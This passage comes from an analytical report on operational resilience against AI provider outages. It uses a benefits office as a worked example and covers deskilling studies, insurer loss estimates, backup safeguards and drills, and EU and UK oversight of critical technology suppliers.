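Manual fallback can limit the harm even when it covers only a small part of the work. Suppose one claimant in ten has nothing else to live on, which makes 1,000 urgent claims a day. The office's 100 caseworkers can decide 2,000 claims a day, so they could decide all the urgent ones if they could identify them. If a price rise had forced the office to cut its staff to 36 caseworkers, they could decide only 720 a day. Over a 30-day outage, 8,400 people in urgent need would get no decision. If the caseworkers were also out of practice and took twice as long, the number would be 19,200.

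The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill when they work with AI comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

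A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study was observational, so patients in the earlier and later periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. The centres also became much busier. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. The researchers also did not test whether doctors would have regained their skill after a few weeks without AI, which would matter in a long outage.

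The evidence from aviation is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation step by step. The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, though a little rusty, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out which instrument had failed. Deciding a benefit claim is closer to those mental tasks than to handling the controls, so the result is a small warning for the office, though it comes from a very different job.

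Both studies tested people who had learned the work before the automation arrived. A caseworker who joined later may never have decided a routine claim unaided. If employers stop training people, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the loss could be much larger than either study found, but neither measured it.

### What insurers have modelled

Insurers have estimated the losses from cloud failures longer than any on public record. In *Cloud Down* (2018), the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that if one of the three largest cloud providers in the United States went offline for three to six days, businesses would lose between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion. Insurers would cover $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion of that. The report calls the event a cyber incident, but the estimate is also a reasonable guide to accidents, because a business loses much the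 same sales whether an attacker or a faulty update stopped the service.

Scenarios that depend on an attacker can produce much higher figures. In *Counting the Cost* (2017), Lloyd's and the firm Cyence imagined activists planting a fault in the software that lets many cloud customers share a machine. The estimated loss averaged $4.6 billion for a large event and $53 billion for an extreme one, but could reach $121 billion. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

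The $3.5 trillion is output lost across the whole economy over several years after an attack on a payments system, while the *Cloud Down* figure covers businesses' losses from a cloud provider outage lasting a few days. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that attacks are hundreds of times worse than accidents. Some of it probably does reflect a difference between attacks and accidents, though, because an attacker can choose the most damaging target and moment.

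None of these scenarios concerns an AI provider, and the cloud estimates date from before institutions relied on foundation models. In those estimates, each extra day of outage also adds roughly the same cost, a little over $2 billion in *Cloud Down*. That may suit a shop, which loses a day's sales for each day it is closed, but for the benefits office it would miss the jump after the tenth day. Even the shortest outage in *Cloud Down* costs several times California's billion-dollar threshold, yet the report predicts no deaths.

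### From late payments to mass harm

Accidental infrastructure failures kill people. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) attributes about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003. That one city's toll exceeds California's threshold of 50 deaths, and no attacker was involved. But the blackout cut off electricity, which people need more immediately than any AI service.

Britain's introduction of Universal Credit also provides some evidence of what late benefits do. New claimants at first had to wait at least six weeks for money, about as long as the first people in the queue would wait after a 30-day outage. The Trussell Trust (2018), a charity that runs food banks, found that demand for food banks rose by an average of 52% in areas that had had the new benefit for at least a year, compared with 13% in areas where it had just arrived. The charity was campaigning for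 changes to the benefit, and the wait was only one of the benefit's features. Still, a long stoppage would probably cause hunger and debt, and could plausibly cause some deaths among millions of people without money.

A national catastrophe would probably require several sectors to lose their AI for weeks, after letting their manual fallback decline and during another crisis. Each condition has a partial precedent. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 working days, the Polish doctors seem to have lost some skill within months, and the pandemic overwhelmed benefits offices. Nobody has seen all three conditions together or published an estimate of how likely that is. The least likely condition is a stoppage lasting weeks, because most institutions could switch to another model in that time unless the same cause had disabled it too.

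The claim that such failures could end civilisation lacks a detailed account of how that would happen. Kulveit and colleagues assume neither an attacker nor a misaligned AI, but their argument doesn't involve a sudden outage, and they don't show in any detail how people would lose access to food and energy. Kasirzadeh includes a sudden failure, but attackers cause it. To combine the two arguments, someone would have to show why people who had lost their AI services, but still had their farms, power stations and governments, could not rebuild. For the benefits office, the worst case worth planning for in detail is a stoppage of several weeks during a recession.

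## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

No single safeguard would be enough for the benefits office during a stoppage of several weeks. A second provider helps only while its own service is running, and the caseworkers can handle only the most urgent claims. The office therefore needs a combination of safeguards, and it also depends on regulators and insurers for things it cannot arrange itself.

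*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers financial firms a method that would also suit the office. It sorts AI services by how well an institution could manage without them. A service is substitutable if another model or provider could take over in an acceptable time, degradable if the work could continue in a reduced form, and irreducible if there is no workable fallback. Shelby argues that a fallback without staff or practice is not a safeguard, so a service that depends on one is irreducible, even if the institution's records classify it differently.

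The office can choose from five main safeguards, which cover different events.

| Safeguard | One provider stops | All providers stop | Price doubles | Software firm closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Yes | No | Only if the rival's price holds | Only if it comes through another firm |
| Smaller model run in-house | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the office can run it alone |
| Manual fallback | Urgent claims | Urgent claims | Urgent claims | Urgent claims |
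| Contract terms | No | No | Until the contract ends | No |
| Exit plan | No | No | Makes leaving cheaper | Shortens the gap |

### Five safeguards and their drills

**A second provider** can be a cold, warm or hot backup. With a cold backup, the office has a contract but sends no work. With a warm backup, it sends a few real claims every day. A hot backup takes over automatically within seconds. A warm backup that handles 5% of automated claims, or 400 a day, would suit an office that can wait an hour. Warm backups usually fail for simple reasons, such as an expired key, instructions that nobody updated after a rule change, or an account limit that allows 400 claims a day but not 8,000.

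In the drill, the office switches off the main service for an hour on a busy morning and sends everything to the backup. The office automates about 1,000 claims an hour, so if the backup costs ten cents more per claim, the drill costs $100. The drill cannot test whether the backup would have enough capacity in a real outage, when the failed provider's other customers would also be using it. The office would need to reserve that capacity, which costs extra.

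**A smaller model on the office's own machines** would keep working through a price rise at every provider or a government order to withdraw a model. Suppose the office needs two servers at $300,000 each, which last four years, and an engineer at $150,000 a year. That comes to $300,000 a year before electricity. At 250,000 tokens a claim, the servers would have to process about 70,000 tokens a second over an eight-hour day, so the office should test them at that rate before it buys. The model may also be less accurate, and it will go out of date if the engineer leaves and the rules change. The office can test this safeguard by disconnecting from the internet for a morning, which often exposes a forgotten dependency, such as a login service that runs in another company's cloud.

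**Manual fallback** fails when the office has cut its staff, when caseworkers are out of practice, or when nobody can tell which claims are urgent. In the drill, caseworkers spend a day deciding routine claims without AI while a manager counts the decisions and the errors. If they average 10 claims each instead of 20, the office needs 100 caseworkers, not 50, to handle its 1,000 urgent claims a day.

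These practice days can also show whether the AI is getting worse. Shelby advises firms to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure. If 60 caseworkers each practise six days a year, they decide 7,200 claims without seeing the AI's answers, or about 144 a week over 50 weeks. At the current error rate of 6%, the AI would get about nine of those wrong each week. If the office treated 17 or more errors in a week as a failure, it would have a false alarm in fewer than one week in a hundred. If the error rate doubled, the office would have a slightly better than even chance of noticing each week. It would probably miss the four-weekly pay fault, which adds only one percentage point to the error rate.

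**Contract terms** can limit price rises and guarantee notice. The office needs 45 working days to move to a new model, so it should ask for at least 90 calendar days' notice. If the software firm charges 5% more for such terms, they cost $50,000 a year. A refund clause is worth much less. The office pays about $83,000 a month for AI, so a 10% refund after a bad month would return $8,300.

A strict price cap can bankrupt the firm if its provider raises prices. Suppose the firm pays its provider $0.30 of the $0.50 it charges per claim, and has promised to raise its own price by no more than 10%. If the provider doubles its price, the firm pays $0.60 per claim but can charge at most $0.55. The office should therefore ask whether the firm has matching terms with its provider. As a drill, a manager can send the contracts team a mock letter announcing a doubled price, then time how long they take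 to find the relevant clause and the deadline for objecting.

**An exit plan** sets out how the office would carry on if its software vendor closed. It includes a recent copy of the records, the model's instructions, the test claims and the name of a firm that has agreed to take over. Storing a second copy of 100 terabytes at $20 a terabyte a month costs $24,000 a year. Such copies often lack attachments or are in a format that only the vendor's software can open. The office can check for both problems by restoring 1,000 random claims without the vendor's help and deciding them in another application.

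### Choosing a substitute model task by task

A model's overall ranking is a poor guide to how well it would decide claims. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a method from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that rates models separately for different kinds of work. It sorts 452 public tests into 41 work activities, such as processing information or making decisions, and combines those into 38 areas of banking.

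Each test gets a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the best models score, coverage is the share of recent models with a published score, and recency measures how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1, and their product is the test's weight. A test with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 separates the best models well, but its weight is only 0.054 because few of the newest models have taken it. The method then compares models in pairs, much as chess ratings compare players, and tests with higher weights affect the ratings more.

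The multiplication can give too little weight to specialised tests. A test on disability benefit rules would count for little if few developers reported a score, even if it was the most relevant test available. Hudson recommends the ratings only for a first screening. But testing every model in-house is impractical, because each must first pass security, legal and data checks. The office could use public ratings to choose two or three candidates, then test those on its own past claims.

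It should score each step separately. Suppose two candidates get these results, and their errors at different steps are independent.

| Step | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the form and evidence | 99% | 93% |
| Working out income | 98% | 97% |
| Applying the rules | 90% | 97% |
| Average of the three | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| All three steps correct | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Models A and B tie on average, and neither matches the current model, which gets 94% of claims right. But if Model A handled the first two steps and Model B applied the rules, together they would get 94.1% right. Both models would have to be working, so if each is down 0.5% of the time, independently of the other, the combination is down about 1% of the time.

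A substitute model used during outages can share the current model's mistakes without making matters worse. The joint-error test matters when the office also wants the substitute to check the current model's decisions.

### What the two main options cost

The office will most likely choose between keeping a second provider on warm standby and keeping enough trained staff to handle urgent claims. The costs below are invented, but they use the office's earlier figures where possible.

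| Option | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Connection and first tests cost $400,000, spread over four years | $100,000 |
| | Standby fee of $10,000 a month | $120,000 |
| | 400 claims a day at $0.60 instead of $0.50 | $10,000 |
| | Two rounds of tests a year on 1,000 claims, with two people for 20 days each | $21,200 |
| | **Total** | **$251,200** |
| Staff for urgent claims | Six practice days for each of 60 caseworkers, with paid cover at $250 a day | $90,000 |
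| | Adding an urgency question to the form and checking the answers | $10,000 |
| | **Total** | **$100,000** |

The comparison also assumes 250 working days a year, 1,000 urgent claims a day, 20 claims a day per caseworker, and at least 50 of the 60 trained caseworkers at work on any day. It assumes the second provider can take all 8,000 automated claims and, most importantly, that the office would employ those 60 people anyway. If the office had cut its staff to 20 because the AI could handle harder claims, keeping another 40 just for emergencies would cost $2.5 million a year. The staff option becomes the more expensive one once the office has to keep three people it would not otherwise need.

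Practice mainly changes which people wait and does little to reduce how many. Without a plan, caseworkers in an outage would carry on with their usual 2,000 harder claims a day, about 200 of them urgent. With a plan, they would decide all 1,000 urgent claims each day and postpone 800 of the harder ones. Over 30 days, 24,000 more people with nothing else to live on would get a decision. Clearing the postponed claims afterwards would cost $300,000 in overtime at the normal rate.

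The second provider would help claimants little in a short outage, because the office can lose its AI for up to ten working days without deciding any claim late. It would help far more if the software firm closed. The office put the chance of that at 3% a year and needed 60 working days to find a replacement. By the same calculation as for a 30-day outage, a 60-day stoppage would make two million claims late, or an average of 60,000 a year. A working backup would prevent these for about $4 each, or about $125 each if the chance of closure were only 0.1%. But the backup protects against closure only if the office buys it through a different software firm, which many buyers might overlook because they are thinking about provider outages.

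The office should start with the practice days, which cost little while it still has the staff and are useful no matter why the AI has stopped. Adding the second provider would bring the total cost to about $350,000 a year, or about 5% of the $7.25 million the office spends on AI and caseworkers.

### Rules for critical suppliers

An office can test its own backup, but it cannot inspect Amazon's. Financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom now have some power to inspect it.

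The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies, among others, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. These firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, report serious incidents, test their systems and plan how to leave suppliers that support their critical work.

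DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. To choose them, the three European financial supervisors collected the firms' registers (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They then considered how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 companies (Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, 2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology firms (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). It does not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The supervisors must update the list every year, so it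 may have changed.

A company on the list faces yearly risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The supervisors can fine a supplier that withholds information, and they issue recommendations, which a supplier can decline if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using the supplier, but that could cause the kind of stoppage DORA is meant to prevent.

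In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England and two other financial regulators oversee them together. The first four, from 13 July 2026, were the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026)). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft also build AI models, but the oversight applies only to specific services that the financial system depends on, so it doesn't automatically include those models.

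Critical third parties to the UK financial sector must manage risks to their services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The financial regulators can demand information from these companies and make further rules. They can also ask for a formal review of a company, much as they already do with banks, according to Claims Journal (2024).

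Leaving AI developers off the list of designated providers is becoming harder to defend. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. After the first designations were announced in July, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). In November a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that financial firms rated most important (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). A bank that uses a model through a cloud company may still get some indirect protection, because regulators oversee the cloud company.

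Both regimes cover only finance. Hospitals, courts, schools and benefits offices use many of the same suppliers, but neither set of regulators has to consider how an outage would affect them. NIS2, the EU's wider cybersecurity law, requires hospitals, energy companies and many public bodies to manage the risks from their own suppliers, but it has no equivalent of DORA's list. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as health and energy, but those services do not include benefits offices. The finance ministry could still copy the cheapest part of DORA. It could have all 50 offices file a register of their AI suppliers, then look for names that recur.

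### Objections to the rules

Suppliers object mainly to the cost. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that when the UK regulators consulted on their rules, suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information from suppliers. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to charge for the oversight, and suppliers may pass some of that charge on to their customers.

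Oversight could also give false comfort if a bank's managers assume that a supplier on an official list is safe. The FCA says that designation is not authorisation and that firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. The EU supervisors planned to start with about 30 staff for 19 companies, although national regulators also contribute people. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 came four months after its UK designation. That is too soon to judge the regime, but a bank that had relied on the designation alone would have had no backup.

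The regulators' reach is also limited. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control Europe will have over American cloud companies, some of which are listed through their EU subsidiaries. For example, inspectors who saw only AWS's European operation could easily have missed the dependence on Virginia that spread part of the company's October 2025 outage worldwide.

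The effect on competition is less clear. Compliance costs of $5 million would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for one with $50 million. Small suppliers usually escape these costs because regulators don't designate them. But cautious banks may prefer suppliers that regulators inspect, which would increase concentration. PayTechLaw notes that a company can volunteer for the EU list. A supplier is unlikely to do so unless it expects some advantage.

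The strongest argument for the rules is that individual customers cannot see which suppliers they share, but regulators can find out from the registers. According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report, so the problem is large enough to justify some cost. There is much less evidence that oversight prevents outages, because oversight has only just begun.

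### Why one failure can hit every policyholder

Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 institutions, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. On average it pays ten claims a year, or $10 million, and if the losses are independent, it pays more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If the institutions all depend on one AI provider and suffer losses only when it fails, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An annual premium of $10,000 per institution would cover the average, but the insurer would need a hundred years of premiums to pay for the bad year.

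*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI-related threats. Several insurers offered cover for invented facts in AI answers, copyright claims and models that become less accurate over time, but none publicly offered cover for the combined losses when one provider's failure hits many policyholders. Ordinary cyber policies did not make clear whether they covered an individual customer's loss from such a failure, so a claim would depend on the exact wording. The researchers worked from public materials, including marketing, and warn that the contracts themselves may cover less.

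Insurers are also excluding AI from more policies. Since January 2026, American insurers that use standard forms from Verisk, an insurance data company, have been able to add a clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion that applies to several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control their exposure to a shared failure by excluding large outages at AI providers and capping each policy at tens of millions of dollars.

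Even a policy that covers a supplier's outage usually pays only after a waiting period, often eight hours or more. OpenAI's network failure of 23 July 2026 lasted less than seven hours. The office should ask its insurer in writing how long the waiting period is and whether the policy covers price rises, legal orders, and outages at companies with which the office has no contract.

Leung and colleagues consider six ways to fill the gap, including member-owned insurance pools, a government guarantee and catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose money when a defined event occurs, and the insurer uses that money to pay claims. For AI, the event might be a 48-hour provider outage. But such an outage could be disastrous for a hospital and harmless for the benefits office, so the payout might bear little relation to the losses. The researchers expect customers to diversify their suppliers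 long before such bonds appear.

### Do most developers already keep live backups?

Trout and colleagues state that "most application developers maintain hot backups with different providers", so one provider's failure would not stop every application at once. They cite no source, and the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. If the claim is true, much of the danger from shared providers is already under control, and insurers have less reason to worry.

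Their own report gives reason for doubt, since it notes that developers set up automatic rerouting at their own discretion and that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same three providers. Without such a count, it is hard to know what most developers do.

The Cambridge survey of financial firms doesn't settle the question, because a firm that pays two providers may not be able to move work between them. Cursor's trouble during Anthropic's outage of 3 September 2026 is some evidence against the claim, but Cursor is only one company, and applications whose backups worked would not have made the news.

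The claim may be true of large software firms and false of small ones, but the public evidence doesn't establish either. A useful survey would ask developers when they last sent a full hour of real work through their backup. Until there is such a survey, threat modelers should treat each backup as unproven unless its owner can produce the result of a drill. Even if most developers had hot backups, a sudden switch to them could overload the remaining providers.

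### A checklist for judging a threat model

1. **What harm does it measure?** Hours of downtime are not enough. Look for the number of people affected, how long they can wait and how long the backlog would last.
2. **How far down the supply chain does it go?** A list of direct contracts will miss shared providers, clouds and data centres. Unknown suppliers should count as shared.
3. **Does it multiply small probabilities?** That is valid only if the failures are independent, so ask for the evidence.
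4. **Does it include failures in which every machine works?** Price rises, retired models, legal orders and bankruptcies belong in it, and so do wrong answers from a service that appears healthy.
5. **When was the last drill?** Each safeguard needs a date, a result and the share of the normal workload it carried.
6. **What if everyone uses the same safeguard at once?** Check spare capacity at the backup provider, the supply of trained staff and the insurer's ability to pay.
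7. **Where do the numbers come from?** Measurements, estimates and invented examples should be easy to tell apart, and so should figures from companies with something to sell.
8. **Who has to act, and can they?** A recommendation to improve a provider's testing is of little use to a customer with no contract with that provider.
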